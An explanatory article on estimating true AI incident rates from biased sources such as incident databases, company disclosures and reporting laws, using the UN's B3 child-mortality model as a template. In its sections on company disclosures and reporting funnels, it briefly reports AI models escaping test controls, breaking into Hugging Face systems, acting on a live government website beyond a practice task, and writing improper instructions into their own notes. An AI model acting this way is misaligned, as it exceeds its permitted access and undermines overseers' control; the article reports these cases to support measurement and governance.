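# Estimating true rates of AI incidents from biased reporting sources: what multilevel bias terms can and cannot recover

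## What is an AI incident rate, and why is a count not one?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm. For example, a driverless car hits a cyclist, or police arrest the wrong man after a false match by face-recognition software. Volunteers, international bodies, regulators and some companies keep lists of such events, but every list misses some. Anyone who wants to know how often AI systems cause harm therefore has to estimate how many incidents happened from the ones that were recorded. One proposed method is a statistical model that gives each list its own bias term and estimates a single true rate from all the lists together.

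Such a model takes a series of counts as its input. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an open collection, launched in 2020, whose human editors review submissions, mostly news articles. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it held 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, after fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The totals for past years still change because the editors keep adding old cases. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns that the series is probably an undercount, more so in regions with little media coverage.

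The 55% could have three explanations. People may have used AI more, each use may have become more dangerous, or journalists, victims and editors may have recorded a larger share of what went wrong. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts mix all three. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and concludes that incident databases cannot measure risk without further data on how common the systems are and how often people report incidents.

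Some counts jump too fast for growth in use to be the main reason. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project that collects reports of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping their users' control, logged more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). AI use is unlikely to have nearly doubled in a month, so most of the rise probably came from worse behaviour per use, more reporting, or both. We can't tell which from the count alone.

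### The count as a product

For one source over one period, the three explanations fit into a single line:

```
expected count = exposure × true rate × reporting probability
     E[Y]      =    N     ×     λ     ×          p
```

Exposure (N) is the amount of AI use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The true rate (λ) is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone records them. The reporting probability (p) is the chance that an incident appears in the source. The count is called "expected" because the actual count varies by chance. If the expected count is 300 and incidents happen independently, an actual count from about 265 to 335 would be unremarkable.

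Suppose that people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, that 10 in every million cause harm, and that a database picks up a fifth of the cases. The database then gains 200 records. The next year it gains 300. Here are four accounts of the second year, all with invented numbers:

| | Conversations | Incidents per million | Incidents that occur | Share recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
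| First year | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year: more use | 150 million | 10 | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| Second year: more harm per use | 100 million | 15 | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| Second year: more reporting | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Second year: much more use, half the harm per use | 300 million | 5 | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |

In the last row the chatbot became twice as safe per conversation and the count still rose by half.

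Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a count of harms can't be interpreted without a denominator that measures the opportunities for harm. This is right, but dividing the count by exposure removes only one of the three factors. The result is λ × p, the rate of *recorded* incidents. In the table, the "more harm" and "more reporting" rows have the same exposure and the same recorded rate, 3 per million, although 50% more incidents occurred in the "more harm" row.

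The reporting probability p is itself a product of several probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters: someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If seven in ten incidents got through each filter, only about 12% would reach the database. If one filter then improved to nine in ten, the count would rise by 29% even if the number of incidents stayed the same. Some kinds of incident are also more likely to be reported than others. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media is likely to get through, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes is not. So p is an average across different kinds of incident, and it can change when their proportions change.

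(One wrinkle: the line above supposes that each record stands for one real event. Where a source holds duplicates, p is better read as the average number of records per incident, and it can exceed one.)

### Driverless cars, where the denominator exists

Road traffic is the easiest case. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, 1.9 times as many.

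The order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drove, and NHTSA warns that its counts are not adjusted for mileage. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated the mileage from an industry association's totals and the largest operator's published milestones. By their estimate, mileage grew by a factor of 3.3, from about 57 million miles in 2024 to about 187 million in 2025. The number of recorded crashes nearly doubled over the same period, but the rate fell by more than 40%, from about 9.4 to about 5.4 recorded crashes per million miles.

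This probably means the cars got safer, but the recorded rate is still λ × p, and the reporting rules changed partway through. On 16 June 2025, an amendment to the order added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes and dropped most duplicate reporting. Both changes lower the 2025 count. Mengesha and colleagues don't adjust for this and allow an error of only about 10% on the crash counts.

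At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced roughly 1,760 reports, about 740 more than the actual number. If the miles were spread evenly over the year, the amendment would have had to remove about three-quarters of the reports due after mid-June to explain the whole drop. One rule change probably didn't remove that many, but it could plausibly explain some of the drop, because very minor crashes are common. Waymo, the largest operator, estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

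### Which event, and per what?

A rate also depends on what counts as an event. Over the same 220.6 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles with a serious injury or death, 0.30 with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and 0.71 with any reported injury. These are the company's own figures, but they differ from one another because each counts a different set of crashes.

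The incident databases also define incidents differently. The AIID accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, requires that an AI system led directly or indirectly to harm. It files events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as "hazards".

Mengesha and colleagues propose that every analysis begin with a structured question that makes these choices explicit: among whom, exposed to what, how many of which event, in what period? They call it SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. Subject and opportunity together define the exposure, and the risk event determines which events to count.

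Their main worked case shows how much the wording matters. The quantity to be estimated is the number of conversations per calendar year in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages the idea or fails to discourage it. For 2025, the OECD monitor gives a count of four after duplicates and general trend stories are removed. The AIID gives between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of it from two entries that describe large-scale harm. An estimate based on OpenAI's published figures on its own users is about 4 million.

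Four and 4 million can both be valid answers because they count different things. News reports cover deaths, injuries and lawsuits, but the question is about bad replies, which almost never become news. If the risk event were "deaths", the OECD figure would look far less absurd. The larger estimate also has a weakness, because it assumes that OpenAI's percentages hold for every other company's chatbot. If it is correct, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations at risk tripled from 4 million to 12 million. The rate would then have fallen from 60% to about 33%, much as in the last row of the table above.

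The denominator can be just as hard to choose. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", which for a car is clearly a mile driven. Santoro lists three candidates for AI in hospitals: every output a model generates, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. An invented hospital with 12 harmed patients, 4,000 encounters, 10,000 assisted decisions and 400,000 outputs would have a rate of 3 per thousand encounters, 1.2 per thousand decisions or 0.03 per thousand outputs. All three rates are correct, and they become misleading only when someone compares one hospital's rate per encounter with another's rate per output.

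Often the denominator is unknown. Santoro notes that nearly all of the largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, because neither employers nor vendors have to disclose it.

### Some statistical vocabulary

Most models meant to correct for reporting are Bayesian, which means they assign probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity and update them using data. For example, an analyst knows from court files that 10 incidents happened and finds 2 of them in a database. The analyst considers only two possible reporting probabilities, 20% and 50%.

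The *likelihood* is the probability of the data under each candidate value. Finding exactly 2 out of 10 has a probability of about 30% if the reporting probability is 20%, and about 4% if it is 50%. The data are therefore about seven times as probable under the lower value.

The *prior* is what the analyst believed before looking. With no preference either way, each value gets a probability of one half.

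The *posterior* combines the two. An analyst who starts from even odds ends up 87% sure of the lower value. One who starts out 90% sure of the higher value ends up only 43% sure of the lower one, so with ten incidents the prior still matters a good deal. With 20 found out of 100, it would hardly matter, because even the second analyst would end up favouring the lower value by millions to one.

A *multilevel model*, also called a hierarchical model, estimates values for many groups at once. It assumes that these values come from a shared distribution, which it also estimates. Suppose the crash rates of several driverless car fleets average 5 per million miles, with a standard deviation of 2. A new fleet has had 3 crashes in only 200,000 miles, a rate of 15 per million. Because so few miles provide only limited evidence, a standard multilevel calculation puts the new fleet's rate at about 6.4,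 much closer to the average of the other fleets than to 15.

This pull towards the rest of the group is called *partial pooling*, and it weakens as the fleet gathers more data. If the new fleet had driven 20 million miles with 300 crashes, the estimate would be about 14.4. Because the pull is towards the average of the other fleets, pooling does not correct an error they all share. If they all report only half their crashes, that average is half of what it should be.

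A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. Suppose a shop always weighs two parcels together and the scale shows 10 kilograms. Weighing them together a thousand more times would give the total to the gram, so the total is identified. The separate weights are not, because they could still be 5 and 5 kilograms or 9 and 1.

Unlike ordinary uncertainty, this kind does not shrink as data accumulate. It is also easy to overlook, because a Bayesian model still produces a posterior for each parcel. If the prior puts the first parcel at about 7 kilograms, the estimates will be about 7 for the first and 3 for the second. They will appear in the same format as any other estimate, even though the thousand extra weighings contributed nothing to the split.

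### Learning the bias from the sources themselves

An incident count depends on exposure, the true rate and the reporting probability, and a count from a single source can't separate their effects. Multilevel bias models combine several sources in the hope of doing better. The sources cover the same underlying incidents with different reporting probabilities, so differences between their counts should give some information about how each source errs.

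When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, more than six times as many. Part of that gap reflects wider coverage, and part reflects different definitions and the monitor's tendency to split one story into several entries. A model can use the gap to estimate how the two sources compare with each other. Estimating the true rate also requires knowing how far each source is from the full set of incidents, including those that appear in neither.

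## Who records AI incidents, and what does each source miss?

An AI incident can get onto a list because a journalist writes about it, the company involved chooses to publish it, or a law requires someone to report it. How a source learns of incidents largely determines which ones it misses, and therefore what its bias term has to account for.

### Databases built on news coverage

Most public data on AI incidents comes from the press. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is open to the public, and its editors decide what goes in. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) used a copy taken on 27 July 2026, when the database held 1,597 records. It held 1,140 in 2025, according to the trade article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

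In September 2026, the newest entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database came from local US television stations, a Swiss news site, Australia's public broadcaster and a district attorney's press office. One was based on an article from October 2022. Another concerned an attack in autumn 2024 and was added only when the case came to trial. The totals for past years keep changing because of late additions like these.

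The OECD offers the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to policymakers as an evidence base, and it is also open to the public. It added about 330 reports a month in 2025. The monitor relies mostly on software to gather news reports and group those that seem to describe the same event. A change to the software could change the count even if the news stayed the same, and the count could also change if the press published more or fewer articles about AI.

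A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), is public and curated by hand, like AIID. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms that not everyone would call AI.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three. They first screened the OECD records for cases where an AI system had contributed to actual harm, then grouped records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. Since AIID had fewer than 1,700 records at the time, AIAAIC must have contributed more than 1,100 incidents that AIID lacks.

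The merged data also often lacks the date on which the harm began. Allmendinger and colleagues used 1,901 incidents for part of their analysis, but 865 of these had no such date, so they had to use the date under which the database listed the case. A time series built from such records partly tracks when the databases filed cases.

All three collections share the biases of news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent harms that are slow or spread thinly over many people.

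### What counts as one incident?

Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. AIID treats an ongoing episode and any lawsuits and investigations that follow as a single incident. This avoids counting the same harm each time the press reports on it, but one entry can cover a single victim or hundreds.

In AIID, the measured increase in harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm from 2024 to 2025 depends heavily on whether one counts all entries, entries about individuals, or estimated conversations. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries for 2024, each describing one person, and twelve for 2025. Of those twelve, six described individual people, three described safety tests in which testers got a chatbot to give bad replies, and three were composite accounts of a wider problem. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold and the number about an individual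 rose threefold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to at least 10,014.

Company disclosures also leave it unclear what counts as one incident. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, one of which covered 27 separate occasions when a model wrote improper instructions into its own notes. In October, Anthropic described a model that submitted 20 incomplete applications to a live government website. The OpenAI case could reasonably count as one incident or 27, and the Anthropic case as one or 20.

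### What companies choose to publish

US companies mostly decide for themselves whether to disclose AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US legal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Rules written for other purposes can still apply. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks, and a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Alarming behaviour that a company sees in its own tests may not trigger any of these rules.

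For most of the period that the databases cover, companies published little of this kind. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI said that models it was evaluating had escaped their controls, reached the internet and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, other developers then quickly identified similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. (The Loss of Control Observatory's count nearly doubled in the same month. The publicity may explain part of that, because people had a new reason to look for such cases and report them.)

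OpenAI then disclosed its six incidents on 16 September. The oldest dated from the previous October, about eleven months before it became public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes the procedure the company adopted that day. Any employee can flag a suspected case. The company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, usually involving third parties, take longer. OpenAI alone decides which track a case belongs to, though employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

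Anthropic's October disclosure concerned events in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when that copy failed to load, it found the real one. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, along with other unintended actions by its models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that a new White House task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and then put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents the same month.

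Within about four months, the largest laboratories went from saying very little to publishing batches of incidents under a written procedure, and the government was demanding more. The number of published laboratory incidents would have risen steeply over those months even if the models' behavior had not changed.

The number of unpublished incidents is hard to estimate. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article published by the news site Axios on 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from anonymous sources and combines internal tests with real-world use, and failed attempts with successful ones. Most of the incidents were not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies, and many would not meet the definition of an AI incident used here.

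The figure also depends on how much the companies test. Mills reports that they conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic's published results show that one model tried to escape a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments designed to make the task impossible without escaping. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts, and doubling the testing would produce 30,000 from the same model. The natural exposure for such a count is the number of test runs, which outsiders rarely know.

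Some voluntary reports are never made public. In April 2025 MITRE, a US non-profit, opened a site where companies can confidentially share reports of attacks on AI systems. Companies may report more because the site is confidential, but outside analysts can't use those reports.

### Company filings as a check

Securities law offers a way to measure how often companies discuss incidents that are already public. Companies listed in the US must tell investors about anything a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements.

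Chincholikar and Chawla could link 307 of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 or later to 21 US-listed companies, with Alphabet and Meta accounting for more than half of the 307. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current filings for the twelve months after the incident. Filings specifically identified four of the 307 incidents (1.3%). For three more, a filing described a legal consequence without naming the incident. For 278 of the remaining 300, filings contained generic warnings about AI risk, but only 84 of those warnings matched both the technology and the kind of harm.

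Companies mainly disclosed incidents that had cost them money or led to formal legal or regulatory action. Two examples are Zillow, which reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors' driverless-car unit Cruise, at about $478 million. Severity had no clear influence on disclosure, but with only seven disclosures the study was unlikely to detect one. Companies made a substantive disclosure in 2 of the 42 cases in the most severe group.

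Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar figure in the wider merged data. Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could compare with filings. For half of those incidents, the company had not even named the relevant type of risk, either before the event or in its next filing.

Using 1.3% as the reporting probability for companies would be a mistake, because all 307 incidents were publicized enough to enter AIID and each record named a company the researchers could identify. Failures that companies handled quietly are missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and Chincholikar and Chawla don't claim to know which way this biases the result. The low share also doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because most incidents may not matter to investors.

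Mentions of AI in company filings can't replace incident reports. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. A model that treated those mentions as a signal of harm would estimate a sixfold increase in two years, but most of that increase probably reflects lawyers adding risk language to the filings.

### What the law requires

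A few laws do compel reports about AI specifically. The table sets out who must report under each one, and where the reports go.

| Rule | Who must report | Which events | Who receives the reports | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | Serious incidents | National authorities | No duty to publish |
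| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models that the Act classes as a "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State officials | No duty to publish |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State officials | No duty to publish |
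| US crash-reporting order | Named vehicle manufacturers and operators | Certain crashes | The road-safety regulator, NHTSA | Yes |

Only the crash reports yield a public count. The European reports go to different bodies, none of which has a mandate to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Under all five rules, the company is the first to judge whether an event qualifies, which is fairly easy for a crash but much more open to dispute for a "loss of control".

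California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI did notify the EU authorities (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*), so the event it considers its most severe of this kind was reportable in the EU but not under SB 53. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over the same event (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

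OpenAI had described the incident publicly, so the lawsuit could discourage later reporting if other companies conclude that it is safer to stay quiet. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. It also wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. If Mills's sources are right, such a rule would cover tens of thousands of events, and a regulator's count could rise sharply from almost nothing within a year.

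California's rules may well change. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 18 November, the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Officials must also decide how to sort the incident reports they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the choices that will shape the system for years. Illinois and New York have used California's SB 53 as a model, so a change in California could spread.

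### Where incidents drop out

The funnel of six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe applies to every one of these sources, though different harms fail at different points.

*Detection* fails when nobody is in a position to notice an incident. If an AI note-taker writes a false statement into a patient's medical record, someone has to read the record to catch it. One such case reached AIID in September 2026, but errors in records that nobody rereads won't be reported. Laboratories also have trouble detecting incidents involving their own models. OpenAI conceded in September that it had lacked the security controls to catch some of the behaviour it was disclosing.

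*Attribution* fails when people see the harm but don't connect it with AI. Someone who loses money to a caller with a cloned voice may report an ordinary fraud. A hacked company may detect the intrusion without learning that an AI agent carried it out, or whose agent it was. Even when an incident reaches AIID, it is often unclear who was responsible. Chincholikar and Chawla found that 398 of their 1,389 incidents named only individuals or unspecified actors, and another 400 named organisations that they could not identify with confidence. Any model with a separate rate for each company would have to leave out more than half of these incidents.

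*Recording* requires someone to keep evidence. A company that runs its own chatbot can log conversations, but anyone can download an open model and run it on a private computer, where its developer can't see how it is used. Matias and Zhang argue that such models urgently need an independent reporting system because rules for a few large developers don't cover them.

At the *disclosure* stage, the holder of the record decides whether others will see it. Harms with no particular victim are disclosed least, because no specific person can sue or complain. Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings named the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system had failed or come under attack, but for only 2% of incidents that damaged things like public debate, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

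*Capture* is the step at which a database finds the report. A database can miss a public court judgment if its editors don't read the language it's written in. It is much more likely to capture a robotaxi crash in San Francisco, but even for driverless cars, researchers have to compare AIID with official crash reports to learn how many crashes AIID misses.

The last filter is scope. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include events in which AI systems nearly cause harm, which is wider than the OECD monitor's definition. SB 53 covers only a few severe categories. In California, scope was the only filter that excluded the Hugging Face incident.

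### Sources that depend on the same news

The three public databases draw on the same news coverage, so their records are not independent. All three can list the same widely reported lawsuit, and they will probably all miss a harm that no journalist covers. Company disclosures also feed this coverage, since OpenAI's announcements became news stories within hours. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent laboratory incidents from AI companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, which suggests that the mandatory reporting systems contributed little to what the databases could record.

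The table below gives a judgement for each source, based on the evidence above. "Too low" means the source records fewer incidents than occur within the subject it covers.

| Source | Direction of bias | Likely drift | Dependence on news coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Too low, especially for slow or diffuse harms and outside English; a few entries cover thousands of alleged harms | Up with press interest and editors' time; recent years keep growing as old cases arrive | Strong |
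| OECD monitor | Too low, partly offset when one event becomes several entries | Follows the volume of AI news and changes to the software | Strong |
| AIAAIC | Too low for harms; also includes controversies | Up with press interest and editors' time | Strong |
| Voluntary company disclosures | Too low for harm to the public; weighted towards behaviour in tests | Sharply up since July 2026; could fall if lawsuits discourage candour | Weak at first, but disclosures become news |
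| Company filings | Far too low; favours incidents with financial or legal consequences | General warnings about AI have multiplied, while specific reports remain rare | Weak, though researchers choose which incidents to look for from news-based lists |
| EU reports | Unknown to outsiders; the legal definition excludes many harms | Probably up as companies learn the rules | Little |
| California and New York reports | Far too low for harm in general, because of high thresholds | A jump if the thresholds change; New York starts in 2027 | Little |
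| US crash reports | Probably the least incomplete, for the companies covered | Down in June 2025, when the order dropped some minor crashes and most duplicates | Little |

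## How does a multilevel model with a bias term for each source work?

The best-developed model of this kind estimates how many children die before their fifth birthday. The United Nations has used it since 2013. *Global Estimation of Child Mortality Using a Bayesian B-Spline Bias-Reduction Model* (Alkema and New, 2014) describes the method, called B3 for "Bayesian B-spline Bias-reduction".

B3 estimates the under-five mortality rate, which is the number of babies per 1,000 born in a given year who would die before turning five if that year's death rates continued. A country that registers every birth and death can calculate this rate from its register. But in 2013, 60 countries had no register data, and many other countries had registers that missed deaths. For these countries the UN relies on surveys and censuses that ask women about their children. Some surveys ask for the date of every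 birth and death, which gives the rate directly. Others ask only how many children a woman has had and how many have died. Demographers then use a model to turn the answers into rates, and call the results "indirect".

Both methods can make a whole series too high or too low. Mothers forget or misdate deaths from long ago, and the conversion model may not suit the country. Where HIV is common, the data also leave out children whose mothers have died and cannot be interviewed, and these children were more likely than others to die.

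The 2013 database covered 194 countries, with about 9,500 observations in about 1,130 series. Registers supplied 110 series and 2,968 observations. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), an international programme that collects full birth histories, supplied 218 series with almost as many observations as the registers. The sources often disagreed. Papua New Guinea had only five series, and their estimates were far apart.

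The UN's previous method drew a smooth curve through each country's data points. It gave every point the same weight and assumed that none was biased (Alkema, New and colleagues, 2014, *Child Mortality Estimation 2013*). One low survey could therefore pull the whole curve down, as the 2006–07 Demographic and Health Survey did in Pakistan.

### Truth plus error

B3 starts from a simple equation:

```
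log(observed rate) = log(true rate) + error
```

If the true rate is 100 and a survey gives 80, the observed rate is 0.8 times the truth, and the error is log(0.8), or about −0.22. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so an error of −0.22 means 20% too low whether the true rate is 100 or 10. For AI incidents, the reporting probability takes the place of the 0.8, so a database that records a fifth of all incidents has an error of log(0.2), or about −1.6.

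The equation can't be solved on its own because it has one known number and two unknowns. The rest of the model consists of assumptions about how the true rate and the errors can vary.

### A smooth curve for the truth

B3 assumes that the true rate changes fairly smoothly. It builds each country's curve out of B-splines, which are small bump-shaped curves spaced 2.5 years apart, each ten years wide:

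```
log(true rate in year t) = a1 × B1(t) + a2 × B2(t) + a3 × B3(t) + ...
```

The coefficients a1, a2 and so on set the height of each bump. Each step from one coefficient to the next equals the previous step plus a random disturbance. If the disturbances are all zero, the curve is a straight line on the log scale, so mortality falls by the same percentage every year. Larger disturbances let the curve bend more.

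When a country has few data, it is hard to judge how much its curve should bend, so B3 estimates the typical size of the disturbances partly from other countries. It doesn't pool the level of mortality or its trend during the years with data, because Alkema and New didn't want to lower the estimate for a country with little information just because a neighbour had made great progress. Anyone who adapts the model also has to decide what the groups should share.

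### A bias for each series

The error of a survey or census observation has two parts, a bias and random scatter:

```
error ~ Normal(bias, scatter)
bias  = level + slope × (years of recall − 10)
```

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and the two quantities in brackets are the average and the standard deviation. The scatter covers sampling error, which statisticians can usually calculate from the survey, and other random errors, which the model estimates. For source types other than the DHS, B3 uses a distribution that allows more extreme values, so that a single extreme observation doesn't shift the curve too much.

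Each series has its own bias, so all the observations from one survey share the same level and slope. Years of recall are the years between the deaths and the interview. If a survey has a level of 0.10 and a slope of 0.01, its figures are about 5% too high at five years of recall, 11% too high at ten years, and 16% too high at fifteen.

This slope describes how errors from memory and method change as the recall period gets longer. The recall period starts again from zero with each new survey, so the slope does not measure drift. B3 has no term for drift, in which a survey programme gets steadily better or worse at finding deaths. Individual surveys can differ, but B3 assumes that a survey type has the same average bias in 1990 as in 2010.

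### Learning the bias from other countries

If a country has two surveys, and one gives 90 and the other 110, nothing in those numbers shows which is wrong. The multilevel part of the model brings in evidence from elsewhere. It assumes that surveys of the same type err in similar ways:

```
level of a series ~ Normal(mean for its source type, spread for its source type)
```

The slopes get a distribution of the same form. B3 estimates the means and spreads of these distributions at the same time as the curves and the individual biases.

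For example, suppose ten countries each have a complete register and a survey of the same type. The surveys are about 10% above the registers on average, with a standard deviation of about 15%. An eleventh country has no register, and its one survey of this type gives 110. Correcting for the average bias gives an estimate of 100, and the variation between surveys gives a 90% range of about 78 to 128. If a second survey of the same type gives 132, the estimate rises to about 110 and the range narrows to about 92 to 130.

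If the ten registers actually missed a fifth of all deaths, the surveys would seem to overstate mortality by much more than they do, and the model would correct the eleventh country's 110 to 80 instead of 100. The estimate for a country with no register would then contain the registers' error, and nothing in the output would reveal it.

Real comparisons are less direct than the one in this example. Paulson, Okonek and Wakefield (2026), in *A Survival Framework for Estimating Child Mortality Rates using Multiple Data Types*, count 32 countries that have both some register data and full birth histories from one of the two largest survey programmes. Even in those countries, the UN doesn't usually use survey data for years that a register covers. Much of the comparison therefore depends on the smooth curve to link survey years to register years.

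B3 estimated large biases. The Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey (MICS), an international programme, provided many of the indirect estimates. If the true rate five years before the survey is 100, a new MICS series could put it anywhere from about 87 to about 143, even before any random scatter. Conversely, a MICS figure of 100 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 70 to 115. Random scatter generally added less uncertainty than these lasting differences between series, so interviewing more women in the same survey would not help much. In Pakistan, the model estimated that the low DHS was biased downwards, and the curve followed the registration data instead.

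### What fixes the level

The model can estimate that a survey is 10% too high only if it has a reference for the true value. B3 mainly uses complete registers as that reference. It assumes their errors average zero, with a standard deviation that can be as small as 2.5%. The UN decides which registers count as complete before anyone fits the model. It counted Mexico's register as complete only from 2005 onwards.

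The model also relies on its prior for the DHS. For most source types, the prior for the mean bias is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the data can easily shift the estimate. For the full birth histories from the DHS, it is centred on −0.0123 with a standard deviation of only 0.0056. This prior assumes that DHS series are on average about 1% too low, and almost certainly between 0% and 3% too low. Alkema and New took these figures from an analysis of the UN's 2012 estimates, which came from the older method that assumed no bias in any source. The prior may well be about right, but it isn't an independent measurement of DHS bias.

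Alkema and New treated incomplete death registers, the closest parallel to AI incident databases, differently. In ten countries of eastern Europe and central Asia, including Moldova and Ukraine, registers missed some deaths but showed child mortality levelling off or rising in the early 1990s. Alkema and New believed this pattern was real, so they included two register observations per country from that period and gave them a shared, unknown completeness between 0 and 100%.

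Suppose such a register shows a rate of 20 in 1990 and 24 in 1993. If it captures 80% of deaths, the true rate rose from 25 to 30. If it captures half, the true rate rose from 40 to 48. Either way the rate rose by 20%, so we can estimate the trend from the register, but the level has to come from surveys. The 20% is only correct if the register captured the same share of deaths in both years.

For some of these countries, B3 also used register figures from 2005 onwards as a minimum, because a register that misses deaths can overstate them only by chance. Where an outside assessment suggested that the register captured at least 80% of deaths, a register figure of 20, for example, also implied a maximum of 25 (20 divided by 0.8).

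The UN's model for deaths in the first month of life, described in *Global Estimation of Neonatal Mortality Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Splines Regression Model* (Alexander and Alkema, 2016), has a similar structure but no bias term. Its survey errors are all centred on zero. It models the ratio of deaths in the first month to later deaths before age five, so a survey that misses the same share of both would still give the right ratio. But if a survey mostly misses deaths in the first days of life, the ratio would be wrong and the model would not correct it.

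### How Alkema and New tested the model

To check the model, Alkema and New fitted it only to data collected before 2006. They compared its predictions with the observations they had left out, and its estimates with those from the full database.

The table shows the second comparison, for countries where at least 40 in every 1,000 children died before age five in 1990. A well-calibrated 90% interval should leave about 5% of the later estimates below it and 5% above it.

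| Quantity | B3: below / above the interval | Older method: below / above the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality in 2000 | 4% / 5% | 10% / 6% |
| Mortality in 2005 | 8% / 1% | 17% / 7% |
| Yearly rate of decline, 1990–2005 | 3% / 9% | 6% / 16% |

B3 did clearly better, although the figures for the older method come from a similar earlier exercise, not the same test. Both methods tended to underestimate how fast mortality was falling. B3's predictions for years after 2005 were typically about 11% higher than the removed observations, but its intervals still contained more than 90% of those observations.

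But neither comparison tests the estimates against the true death rates, because the removed observations come mostly from surveys with their own biases and the later estimates come from the same model with more data. If every source, including the registers, missed a tenth of child deaths, the predictions, the later observations and the later estimates would all be a tenth too low, and B3 would score practically the same. The test shows that the model is good at predicting what these sources will report next and how its own estimates will change, but whether the estimated level is right depends on the registers.

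### What the UN uses now

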